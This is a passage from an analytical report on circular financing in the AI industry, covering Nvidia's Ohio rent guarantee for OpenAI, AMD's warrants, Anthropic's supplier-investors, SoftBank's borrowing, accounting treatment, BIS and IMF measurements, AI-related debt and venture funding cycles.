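Nvidia's filing limits its Ohio guarantee to "defined portions of lease and power payments", so it covers only part of OpenAI's rent. *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (Axios, 2026) describes it in the same way. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes it as protecting the value of the data centres rather than the rent, but the filing is the better authority.

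If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia, as guarantor, may take over the lease, require the landlord to look for another tenant, or start a sale. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but it is unlikely to be able to do so if it cannot pay its rent. Nvidia's loss would depend mostly on how quickly someone else rented the buildings. This exposes Nvidia to wrong-way risk, because an OpenAI default would probably come when few companies wanted more AI capacity.

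In return, Nvidia gets a campus that will use only its systems, with limited exceptions, for the length of the leases. Nvidia (2026) also announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose investors already included SoftBank and OpenAI. Nvidia therefore owns shares in both the tenant and the landlord, guarantees part of the rent and supplies the equipment.

Larger sums are still under negotiation. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* reports that Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing financing for chip purchases that could total $350 billion over the life of the project. In August Nvidia also signed memorandums of understanding with several large capital providers, which hope to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia warned shareholders that these may not lead to definitive agreements,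 a warning made more credible by what happened to the $100 billion letter.

### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts' worth of chips over several years from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. According to AMD's securities filing, OpenAI gains the right to buy those shares in stages. The first stage follows delivery of the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. Later stages require further chip purchases and a higher AMD share price, which must reach $600 for the last stage.

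At $600 a share, the whole package would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI buys. AMD would pay none of this in cash. Its other shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, but their shares would have risen from about $165 before the announcement.

The shares rose 24% on the day, adding more than $60 billion to AMD's market value before AMD had delivered anything under the agreement. The discount is partly self-financing because news of the order raises the share price, which makes the warrants more valuable, and OpenAI can sell shares it has earned to help pay for more chips. But if AMD's shares fall, OpenAI's discount shrinks and the price targets for the remaining stages become harder to reach, perhaps when OpenAI is also short of money.

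The filing is a binding contract for the warrants, which reward OpenAI for purchases but do not guarantee them. If OpenAI buys only the first gigawatt, AMD keeps most of the shares but loses most of the expected orders.

### Anthropic and its four suppliers

Anthropic has sold shares to four companies that also supply it with computing. The table lists what they and Anthropic have announced. Amounts given as "up to" are maximums, which the investors pay in stages or subject to conditions.

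| Investor | Announced investment in Anthropic | What Anthropic agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion under agreements of 2023 and 2024; $5 billion more in April 2026, and up to $20 billion later | More than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services and chips over ten years |
| Google | More than $3 billion by early 2025; $10 billion more in April 2026, and up to $30 billion later | Access to up to a million Google chips, worth tens of billions of dollars |
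| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, November 2025 | $30 billion of Azure computing |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, November 2025 | Up to 1 gigawatt of capacity running on Nvidia systems |

Anthropic's investors pay the money they announce in stages, and some of it only if conditions are met. Amazon first agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and it paid the last $2.75 billion of that in March 2024. It agreed to invest another $4 billion that November. Amazon's later $20 billion depends on commercial milestones, and Google's $30 billion depends on performance targets. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included only part of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised three months earlier.

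The purchases are much larger than the investments. Amazon's investments, including all conditional money, come to $33 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon. Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest up to $15 billion, half the value of the Azure contract. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

Anthropic also has more bargaining power than a developer with one backer, because its suppliers compete with each other. Amazon and Google both design their own AI chips, and each wants to keep Anthropic from moving entirely to the other or to Nvidia. Part of their investment therefore pays for business that a rival would otherwise win. That is a sensible commercial reason to invest, but competing to fund the same customer can also lead suppliers to overpay.

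### SoftBank's borrowing for OpenAI

SoftBank funds OpenAI partly with borrowed money. In spring 2025 it agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, with $30 billion from SoftBank itself, and it completed the investment in December. To raise cash, it sold its entire Nvidia holding for $5.8 billion and borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm. In February 2026 it promised OpenAI another $30 billion in three instalments, the last due in October. A month later it signed a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to repay by selling assets or borrowing again.

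SoftBank can't sell OpenAI chips or cloud services on the scale of Nvidia or Amazon, but its stake in SB Energy makes its investment in OpenAI circular too. SoftBank invests borrowed money in OpenAI, and once the Ohio campus opens, OpenAI will pay rent to SB Energy. Nvidia's guarantee on that rent partly protects SB Energy if OpenAI, one of SoftBank's largest investments, fails.

The weak point is that the bridge loan falls due in March 2027, while OpenAI's value depends on profits that may come many years later. If lenders became reluctant to refinance SoftBank, it would have to sell other assets, probably Arm shares, whose price also depends on enthusiasm for AI. Because it has borrowed, SoftBank may not be able to wait for a recovery as an equity investor without debt could.

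### How the accounts treat these deals

US accounting rules allow a company to sell to a customer that it also funds, but they limit the revenue it can record. The company can record revenue only if the contract has commercial substance, meaning that it changes the company's future cash flows, and if the customer will probably pay. It must subtract from that revenue any payments it makes to the customer, including shares and warrants, unless it receives something distinct in return that is worth what it paid.

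The rule affects AMD and Nvidia differently. Suppose a chipmaker sells $10 billion of chips and gives the buyer warrants worth $2 billion. It reports $8 billion of revenue, because the warrants count as a discount. It values the warrants on the day it grants them, so a later rise in its share price increases what the customer receives but not the deduction. If the chipmaker instead pays $10 billion for a stake in the buyer worth $10 billion, it reports the full $10 billion of revenue, because it has bought something of equal value.

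If the chipmaker pays $10 billion for a stake worth only $7 billion, the extra $3 billion is a hidden discount that it should subtract from its revenue. This is the hardest part of the rule to apply, because nobody can observe the true value of a private developer. The best available evidence is the price of the developer's latest funding round, which the chipmaker may have helped to set.

Later changes in the value of a stake do not affect revenue. Nvidia carries most of its private holdings at cost and adjusts them when it observes a new transaction in similar shares, so a funding round at a higher price gives it a gain on the shares it already holds. In the six months to July it recorded $7.5 billion of such gains on private holdings and $150 million of losses. Gains on all its shareholdings made up about 17% of its pre-tax income. These gains appear below operating income, so analysts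 can exclude them by using revenue or operating profit, but those who value Nvidia as a multiple of net income count them as if they would recur each year.

Guarantees and agreements covering unsold capacity are even harder to see, because they appear mainly in the notes to the accounts, with a maximum exposure but no estimate of the likely loss. Nvidia classified its guarantees for neoclouds as credit derivatives and judged their fair value to be insignificant. It signed the $105 billion guarantee after the quarter had closed, so the deal did not affect the July balance sheet, but a note to the accounts describes its terms in some detail.

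Companies have to disclose much less about where their revenue comes from. US rules require them to report how much they earn from any customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, but not the customer's name. Nvidia reported that one direct customer provided 16% of its July-quarter revenue. It also estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI calls itself an AI research and deployment company, but Nvidia gives neither a name nor an amount. Its accounts divide revenue by segment, region and type of customer, but don't show how much comes from companies in which Nvidia owns shares, a figure that would settle much of the argument.

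### The FTC's findings on cloud partnerships

The best inside information on the cloud deals comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic.

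The staff found that the contracts required developers to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The cloud companies also received significant equity, rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases the right to be consulted on decisions or to be an exclusive supplier. Some contracts gave them access to the developers' technology, staff and business information.

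The staff warned that the partnerships could harm competition by making it harder for other developers to get computing and skilled engineers, raising the cost of switching to another cloud, and giving the cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lack. They did not conclude that the deals broke the law or examine whether the resulting revenue misled investors. But their findings confirm that circular spending was written into the contracts, rather than arising because developers happened to choose their investors' clouds.

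The study is dated because it came before the chipmakers' largest investments and the Ohio guarantee. Anthropic has since signed agreements with competing suppliers, which weakens the concern about switching, at least for developers strong enough to attract several backers.

### How circular deals differ from round-tripping

Critics sometimes call these deals round-tripping, a form of accounting fraud in which companies pass money between themselves through sales whose only purpose is to inflate revenue. The goods may be unwanted, overpriced or never delivered, and the parties usually hide the link between the payments. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged former executives of Homestore, an online property company, over such a scheme. Homestore paid vendors inflated prices for things it did not need, and the money came back through a third company as payments for advertising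 on Homestore's site.

The known AI deals lack those features. OpenAI and Anthropic use the chips and cloud services they buy, and they could use more. The investor could lose its money. The companies have publicly announced that the investments and purchases are connected. A secret promise to refund the customer, or equipment that nobody installs, would change that judgement, but the public record contains no evidence of either in these four cases.

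Even a legal, fully disclosed deal between honest companies can lead investors to mistake a supplier's own money for outside demand.

### The charge and the defence

Critics of the deals object that Nvidia uses its very large profits to support customers that lose money, a point Axios made in July. They argue that if those customers could raise the same sums from people with no chips to sell, they would not need Nvidia's guarantee. They see the guarantee as evidence of weakness, because lenders who examined OpenAI's finances would not accept its promise alone on the same terms. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called Nvidia "double exposed", since a slowdown would reduce both its sales and the value of its investments.

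While he ran Nvidia, Huang argued that demand for AI was real and had spread. When Nvidia (2026) reported its July-quarter results, he said that AI now does useful and profitable work, so that "compute is revenue", and that many labs were driving construction, up from one a year earlier. He also argued that the Ohio guarantee covers only defined payments, well short of the site's whole cost or all of OpenAI's obligations. Nvidia's filing supports his account of the guarantee in detail. His claim about demand is harder to judge from Nvidia's accounts, because newer labs may also depend on money from suppliers.

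Nvidia argues more specifically in its filing that neoclouds and developers have plenty of demand but lack the credit history to sign long contracts and borrow at low rates. Many young companies with good prospects face this problem, and a guarantee is a standard remedy. Nvidia's guarantee would end early if OpenAI obtained a satisfactory credit rating, which fits this explanation because OpenAI would then no longer need the support. But Nvidia also gets exclusive use of the site, which shuts out AMD and Google for up to 20 years. The guarantee is partly credit support and partly the price of keeping a customer, and its terms do not show how much Nvidia paid for each.

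Noah Smith argues that the deals are better understood as vendor financing than as fake revenue. The question is then whether final customers will eventually pay enough for AI. If they do, the supplier has sold chips and earned a return on its shares in the AI developer. If they don't, the supplier would have lost much of that business even without the deals, but the deals make its losses larger. Vendor financing ruined some telecom equipment makers, including Lucent and Nortel, when their customers failed.

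Smith's argument about fraud is persuasive, but it does not address the ECB's concern that these deals obscure how much real demand there is. As a rough limit, if every dollar Nvidia spent on shares in the six months to July had come straight back as orders, those orders would have made up about 24% of its revenue for the period. Much of the money did not come straight back, which lowers the figure, but guarantees and unsold-capacity agreements raise it because they support purchases with almost no cash from Nvidia at the start.

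## Measurements of circular financing and the debt around it

Nvidia's filings describe one supplier's deals in detail, but they cannot show how common such deals are across the industry. Two international institutions published broader figures in October 2026. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by the world's central banks, counted investments between AI firms over five years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors financial markets, added up the terms of 14 deals.

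### The BIS count of investments between AI firms

*Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS bulletin (Zhang, 2026), found that 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms, and that 28.7% of the money AI firms invested went to other AI firms.

"AI firm" here includes many companies besides model developers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) uses the term for any provider of AI products and services. For *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) built a database of 1,246 such firms in 32 economies and sorted them into five layers: computing, cloud infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Zhang's count also covers 1,246 firms, so it very probably uses the same list. It includes 972 investment relationships, according to *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), an explainer on the Korean site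 Prism Agenda.

The bulletin treats an investment by one firm on that list in another as circular only if the two firms also trade with each other as supplier and customer. Such investments made up 16.1% of AI-to-AI investments by number but 46.4% by value, so the average circular investment was about 4.5 times as large as the average of the others.

Lee's headline presents the 55% as money circulating inside the industry, but the BIS definition of circular investment is stricter. If 55.2% of investment in AI firms came from other AI firms, and 46.4% of that came from a trading partner, then about 26% of all investment in AI firms was circular by that definition. That is a large share, but less than half the headline figure.

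Even the 26% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. The count records whether two firms trade but not how much, so an investor that puts in $10 billion and sells the recipient $10 million of software counts the same as one that gets the whole sum back in orders. The count can also miss loops, because supply contracts are often private and some loops run through a third company. Nvidia's link to OpenAI partly works this way, because OpenAI rents much of its computing from cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips. The period also ends before some of the largest deals, including Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI and the money that Amazon and Google promised Anthropic in April 2026.

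### The IMF's 14 deals

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarizes the IMF's latest stability report. IMF staff reviewed 14 circular transactions since 2023 and found that these involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

The equity covers only about a fifth of the promised purchases. The debt does not close the gap, because the borrowers have to repay it and lenders are relying on the promised revenue for repayment. About $1.1 trillion therefore has to come from customers or from investors who have not yet paid in. Each dollar of equity came with more than two dollars of borrowing and nearly five dollars of promised orders, so a circular deal can matter more than the supplier's own investment suggests.

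The fourteen deals average $100 billion of commitments each, so they cannot be typical of the industry. IMF staff chose them because they were circular, so the sample has no ordinary deals for comparison. The totals may also count the same spending twice, for example if a developer commits to rent computing from a cloud company and the cloud company commits to buy chips to supply it.

The summary also does not separate signed contracts from announced plans, and a single plan can change the total substantially. Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI was replaced by a $30 billion share purchase, and the $70 billion difference equals nearly a quarter of the IMF's equity figure. OpenAI's promises could also make up most of the commitments, since the German broadcaster DW put its deals at close to $1 trillion.

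### How much demand depends on the financing

Neither count shows how much AI companies would buy if their suppliers stopped funding them, which is what investors care about most. Suppose a developer agrees to buy $10 billion of computing and receives $3 billion from the seller. Without that money, the developer might find another investor and buy the same amount, cut its order by $3 billion, or be unable to buy any of it if the banks and other shareholders put in money only because the supplier did. The BIS and the IMF would record the same deal in all three cases.

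UBS attributed 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue to OpenAI's first gigawatt. This figure compares one customer's orders with one supplier's sales. It overstates circular revenue because it includes chips that OpenAI would buy with money from sources other than Nvidia. The part that UBS expected Nvidia to fund is less than 4% of the projected revenue.

Nvidia's sales have since outgrown the projection, reaching about $175 billion in the six months to July 2026. That is a yearly rate of $350 billion, compared with the roughly $270 billion that UBS's figures imply. The first gigawatt would now be worth about 10% of a year's sales. But Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI have also grown. Nvidia guarantees 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, which would need about $150 billion of its equipment at $35 billion a gigawatt. If OpenAI installed that over three years, it would add $50 billion a year, or 14% of sales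 at the mid-2026 rate. UBS's estimate of OpenAI's share of Nvidia's sales therefore still looks about right, but Nvidia would bear far more of the risk than UBS assumed. The estimate also leaves out the neoclouds whose unsold capacity Nvidia has promised to rent.

Investing in a trading partner can make sense even when the investment supports demand. Zhang's bulletin gives two efficiency reasons for doing so. The first is to secure inputs. When chips are scarce, a developer is more likely to get them if a chipmaker owns shares in it, and the chipmaker can book factory space more confidently if it knows who will buy. The second is to get better information. A supplier sees how much computing a customer uses and whether the customer pays on time, so it can judge the customer's prospects better than an outside lender could. Two analysts quoted by DW made a similar case. Gary Tan argued that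 such links align incentives and help new technologies spread faster, and Slijkerman rejected the label "financial engineering".

The information argument is the stronger of the two, but it depends on what the supplier does with its knowledge. A supplier with targets to meet may keep funding a weak customer to avoid reporting lower sales. One test is whether customers keep buying at similar prices with money from other sources after the supplier's funding ends. They should if the ties are efficient, but their orders should fall if the funding was propping up demand. The largest deals are too recent for this test, and they came during a shortage, when almost any chip would have sold.

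### Wrong-way risk: following one default

Wrong-way risk can affect lenders as well as the supplier that funded a failing customer. Vamvakidis and Wu explain that if a company that has received circular investments ran into trouble, its suppliers' revenue forecasts and the value of their stakes in it would fall, which would weaken the debt that depends on both.

An invented example shows how losses spread between companies. A developer agrees to pay a cloud company $10 billion a year for six years. To build the capacity, the cloud company borrows $30 billion at 8%, which it must repay over the same six years at about $6.5 billion a year. It also spends $1.5 billion a year on power and staff, leaving it $2 billion a year. The cloud company and its chip supplier have each paid $10 billion for shares in the developer. After two years the developer runs out of money.

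The cloud company finds a new tenant, but only at half the rent, because the developer's default has put a lot of computing on the market. It now receives $5 billion a year and owes $8 billion. The chipmaker had expected another $20 billion order for the developer's next data centre, which would have earned it $15 billion in gross profit. The table shows losses in the first year after the default, with and without a rent guarantee from the chipmaker.

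| | No guarantee | Chipmaker guarantees the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $10 billion stake and $5 billion of rent | $10 billion stake |
| Lender | Still owed about $21 billion by a borrower that is $3 billion a year short | Receives its payments while the guarantor can pay |
| Chipmaker | $10 billion stake and $15 billion of profit | $10 billion stake, $15 billion of profit and $5 billion of rent |

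A chipmaker with no shares in the developer and no guarantee would have lost only the $15 billion. The circular deals double that loss. The guarantee shifts part of the cloud company's and its lender's losses to the chipmaker without reducing the total.

Shareholders may lose much more than any of these sums. If investors had valued the chipmaker at 25 times its profit and then decided that $15 billion of annual profit was permanently lost, its market value would fall by $375 billion, ignoring tax. Some of those investors would have borrowed to buy their shares, which Vamvakidis and Wu say has become more common, and they would have to sell as prices fell. Other developers would then find it harder to raise money at the valuations they had counted on, and one of them might also default.

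Wrong-way risk also makes a guarantee less valuable than it looks. A lender with a guaranteed loan loses money only if both the tenant and the guarantor fail. If the tenant has a 10% chance of failing and the guarantor has an independent 2% chance, both fail in 0.2% of cases. If the tenant's failure raises the guarantor's chance to 10%, both fail in 1% of cases, five times as often. A company as profitable as Nvidia could absorb a loss like the one in the table. The danger is greater with guarantors and investors that have borrowed heavily. According to Lee, SoftBank sold bonds in September 2026 and used the money to pay OpenAI the last $10 billion of its latest investment on 1 October. A fall in OpenAI's value would therefore also affect SoftBank's bondholders.

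### Who is borrowing, and against what

How far a default would spread depends on how much debt finances the deals. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), described a shift towards borrowing by the large technology companies. They had long used less debt than other firms because their profits paid for their investments. By 2025 their capital spending exceeded their free cash flow, the cash left after that spending. Selling new shares would have diluted existing owners, while debt let the companies spread the cost of a data centre over its life.

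Most of the hyperscalers' borrowing has been in ordinary corporate bonds. They issued more than $100 billion of these bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities of over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Long maturities protect companies from having to refinance in a bad year, but some will still be repaying the debt after the chips it paid for have gone out of use. Lee cites a Morgan Stanley count of about $450 billion of AI-related bonds by early September 2026, twice the total for all of 2025.

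Private credit has grown alongside the bond market. In private credit, a fund lends directly to a company and usually keeps the loan until the borrower repays it, so the loan has no public price. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from under 1% of all private credit to almost 8%. Extrapolating from forecasts of data-centre investment, they projected that the total would reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

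The lenders' average AI-related loan was $169 million, compared with $90 million for their other loans. They took collateral for 46% of the AI loans and 48% of the rest, and both kinds ran for a little under five years at almost the same interest margin. These similar terms are odd if AI companies are unusually risky or promising. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the future income.

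A third possibility is that many of these loans have little to do with data centres. The study counted every borrower that the data provider PitchBook lists under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech", which includes many software companies, and a $169 million loan would pay for well under 1% of a one-gigawatt site. The data are better evidence of how widely lenders are exposed. About a fifth of private credit funds had lent to an AI-related company. The average fund had made about 5% of its loans to such companies, less than the 8% for the market as a whole, so the larger funds must be more exposed than the smaller ones.

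#### Off-balance-sheet vehicles

Some of the largest projects borrow through separate companies. Suppose a hyperscaler wants a data centre that costs $20 billion. An investment fund sets up a company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to own it. The fund invests $3.2 billion in the vehicle, the hyperscaler invests $800 million, and the vehicle borrows the other $16 billion. The hyperscaler then rents the site for $2 billion a year. Because the hyperscaler does not control the vehicle, it does not have to report the $16 billion as its own debt.

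The hyperscaler does have to record the rent it has committed to pay. Before discounting, that is $40 billion if it signs for 20 years, but only $8 billion if it signs for four years with the option to renew. Four years' rent would not repay the lenders, so they typically ask the hyperscaler to cover part of their loss if it leaves and the site has lost value. This promise appears in the notes to its accounts. The hyperscaler therefore keeps much of the risk of a $16 billion loan but shows less than half of that amount as a liability.

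BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing". They note that banks provide credit lines and guarantees to such vehicles, so a shock could spread to banks that did not make the original loan. Insurance Journal (2026) names Meta among the companies that have popularized the structure, and quotes three of the economists on how it ties hyperscalers more closely to non-bank lenders, including insurers and private credit funds. By late October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a rising share of AI investment.

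#### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds have weaker credit than hyperscalers, so they often pledge their chips as collateral, along with the customer contracts the chips will serve. Whether the chips protect the lender depends on how long they last, which analysts of the industry's profits also disagree about. For example, a neocloud might borrow $8 billion against $10 billion of new chips that lose value evenly over their life, and repay the loan in equal parts over five years.

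| End of year | Loan still owed | Value if chips last six years | Value if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.4 billion | $8.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2 | $4.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 3 | $3.2 billion | $5.0 billion | Nothing |

If the chips had a six-year life, the lender could always recover its money by selling them. With a three-year life, they would cover about two-thirds of the loan after two years and none of it after three. The lender would then depend entirely on the customer's contract. If the customer is a developer that has defaulted, the contract is worth little, and used chips will be cheap for the same reason. Aldasoro and colleagues also noted that investors doubted the long-term value of the collateral behind some large deals.

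Poor disclosure makes this worse. The terms of circular deals are often hard to find out, the BIS warned in its annual report, and borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026). If two lenders each advance $4 billion against the same $5 billion of chips, each believes the chips more than cover its loan, but together they can recover only $5 billion of the $8 billion they are owed.

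Nobody has published a total for AI debt that avoids these problems. Adding up the figures would count some loans more than once, since a bond that pays for an OpenAI data centre could appear in both Morgan Stanley's count of bonds and the IMF's $650 billion. The figures also mix new borrowing over a year with loans outstanding on a given date. They all show AI debt rising, though, and the growth between 2025 and 2026 is too large for differences in definition to explain.

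### How the official warnings hardened

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a "sharp market correction" had become more likely, partly because valuations of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched, according to SiliconANGLE's *New reports add to concerns about potential AI bubble* (2025). By its meeting of 25 September 2026 the committee was also warning that the circular structure of AI finance could amplify losses, as Lee reports.

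In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and to financial stability "moderate" because spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1% of US output. That was half the size of the rise in IT investment in the 1990s and less than a fifth of Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s. But they added that a stock market fall could make the damage larger than these comparisons suggested, and that hidden borrowing could spread the damage to credit markets.

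Six months later the BIS took a much more pessimistic view in its annual report. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the report's opening chapter, lists the sustainability of AI investment among the main pressure points in the world economy. It also reports that, by some estimates, this investment added about a percentage point to US growth in 2025, so an abrupt end to the spending would hurt the wider economy even if no lender failed. BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), the release that accompanied the report, describes AI financing as "increasingly leveraged".

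The annual report also supported the argument that a race for the market leads companies to overspend. In the BIS economists' model, according to Fortune (2026), the industry's combined gain shrinks as competition pushes spending up, and turns negative in bad scenarios. The report warned that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" and a long investment slump. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable* mentions another risk, that supply shortages could hold back production and make the current surge in spending unsustainable.

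The most alarming comparison is with 2008. *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) reports the bank's view that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets on a similar scale, though the BIS did not put a probability on this. The bank's position may have changed less than its bulletin and annual report suggest, because a bulletin gives only its authors' views, while the annual report gives the bank's official view. Still, borrowing grew quickly between the two documents, and they differ most on the risks that debt creates.

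The IMF's October assessment falls between the two. Vamvakidis and Wu describe markets as resilient, with solid growth and strong company earnings, and name an AI-driven correction, government bond yields and cyberattacks as three rising risks. The first two are connected because higher bond yields raise the discount rate that investors apply to distant AI profits. The IMF wants regulators to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, for example by capping bank lending to these sectors and requiring banks to hold more capital against it. In its latest stress test, banks holding 22% of the world's bank assets fell below their regulatory capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier. The published result does not separate out losses on AI, so it does not estimate what an AI bust would cost banks.

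## Venture funding records: the cycle and its concentration in a few developers

Model developers have raised most of their money by selling shares privately, and data firms record those sales as venture capital. The records cover two earlier peaks, in 2000 and 2021, and the slumps that followed them.

### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and other large investors, called limited partners. They promise money at the start and pay it in over several years as the firm finds companies to back. The firm usually charges about 2% a year and keeps a fifth of the profits. The fund lasts around ten years and earns its returns from exits, when a company it has backed lists its shares on a stock exchange or is bought by another company.

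Most venture investments return little. About 6% of deals produce roughly 60% of returns, according to *Venture Capital Has Never Been This Concentrated* (Silverio, 2026), so a firm's results depend on owning shares in a few very successful companies. A firm that invests $10 million in a company that fails loses $10 million, but a firm that declines to invest the same amount in a company whose shares rise a hundredfold misses a gain of nearly $1 billion.

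Large venture funds need giant companies more than small funds do. A firm that wants to triple a $200 million fund and expects to own 10% of each company at exit needs companies worth $6 billion in total. A firm that wants to triple a $10 billion fund and expects to own 3% needs companies worth $1 trillion in total, which few startups could ever supply. In the first half of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital together raised $34.8 billion, or 48% of all the money US venture funds raised, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the industry's US trade association.

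### Why the money comes in waves

Each cycle starts with good exits. Limited partners get cash back and commit more to the next funds. The number of promising startups grows more slowly than the money, so firms bid against each other and prices rise. Higher prices raise the reported value of earlier investments, which helps firms raise more money. Founders then feel less need to list, because private investors will pay as much as the stock market would. Eventually share prices fall or interest rates rise, and listings become rare. Limited partners stop receiving cash and cut their commitments, and startups that need another round struggle to find one.

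*Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), by the economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner, examined more than 4,000 venture investments made between 1987 and 1995. When the money flowing into venture funds doubled, the prices those funds paid for comparable companies rose by 7% to 21%. Good news about startups could have raised both, so Gompers and Lerner also looked at money going into buyout funds, which buy mature companies. Investors often put more money into both kinds of fund at the same time, for reasons that have little to do with startups. The effect on startup prices remained. Companies funded at the higher prices were no more likely to succeed, which suggests that the extra money mostly raised the prices of the same deals.

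Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf reached a more positive conclusion about funding booms in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013). They tracked startups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but the ones that went public were worth more on their first day of trading than those from quieter periods. They also held more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The pattern also appeared when they compared the same investor's deals in busy and quiet periods, so an influx of inexperienced investors cannot fully explain it. They suggest that investors take bigger risks when they expect others to fund the next round.

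A high failure rate after a boom is therefore poor evidence that the boom wasted money. But both studies mostly concern young companies raising modest sums, so they apply more directly to the new AI laboratories that investors funded in 2026 than to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose backers bought in at valuations of several hundred billion dollars and are much less likely to make a hundredfold gain.

### How the 2021 boom ended

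PitchBook and NVCA's figures cover all of the last US venture cycle. Exit value in the table is what companies were worth when they listed or sold, which is much more than the cash their investors received at the time.

| Year | Exit value | Raised by venture funds | Invested in startups | AI share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $302 billion | $65 billion | $156 billion | 25% |
| 2020 | $339 billion | $94 billion | $176 billion | 28% |
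| 2021 | $865 billion | $167 billion | $359 billion | 34% |
| 2022 | $152 billion | $222 billion | $237 billion | 36% |
| 2023 | $117 billion | $111 billion | $166 billion | 42% |
| 2024 | $155 billion | $116 billion | $215 billion | 54% |
| 2025 | $284 billion | $75 billion | $319 billion | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | $2,188 billion | $72 billion | $413 billion | 86% |

Interest rates were very low in 2021, and companies could easily go public. Exits collapsed the next year, but venture funds raised more in 2022 than in 2021 because limited partners were still responding to the earlier good results. Investment in startups did not reach its low until 2023, when it was 54% below the peak. Worldwide, the decline took longer. In KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), quarterly investment falls from $210.8 billion at the end of 2021 to $82.5 billion in early 2024.

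The slump after 2000 was deeper. American startups raised about $105 billion in 2000, roughly 1% of that year's national output, but only about $20 billion in 2003. Investment was about 1.5% of output in 2021 and about 1.6% in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

Few companies that had raised money at 2021 valuations ever announced a lower one. Many kept their old valuation by not raising money again. At the end of 2025, 41% of American unicorns, private startups worth at least $1 billion at their last round, had not raised money since at least 2022, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Others accepted rounds with undisclosed terms, which often protect new investors against losses in exchange for a higher headline valuation.

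Resale prices give a better idea of what happened to them. On Forge, a marketplace for private shares, companies that last raised money in 2021 trade at a median discount of 59.1% to the price of that round, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). The discount is 54.1% for companies that last raised in 2022, 4.7% for 2025 and zero for 2026. The discount was similar when the bank Capital One bought the payments company Brex for $5.2 billion, 58% below its January 2022 valuation of $12.3 billion.

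Companies grouped by the year of their last round differ in more than that date, so Dina goes too far in attributing their discounts to the date rather than to the business. A company that raised money in 2021, did well and raised again in 2025 counts in the 2025 group, so the 2021 group has lost many of its best members. It has also lost some of its worst, because *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026), the source of the data, includes only companies that still have a current price on Forge. In the same data, the discount is 60% for companies that last raised in 2019, well before the peak, and only 31% for 2020. The 59% discount is therefore a fair guide to what happened to companies that put off raising money after the boom, but it overstates what a typical investor of 2021 lost.

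A software company that raised too much in 2021 could cut its staff and live on the cash for years. Frontier developers could not wait out a slump this way, because a developer with multi-year computing contracts would need new money fairly soon. It would have to accept a lower valuation in public or fail to pay its suppliers.

### The 2026 record, quarter by quarter

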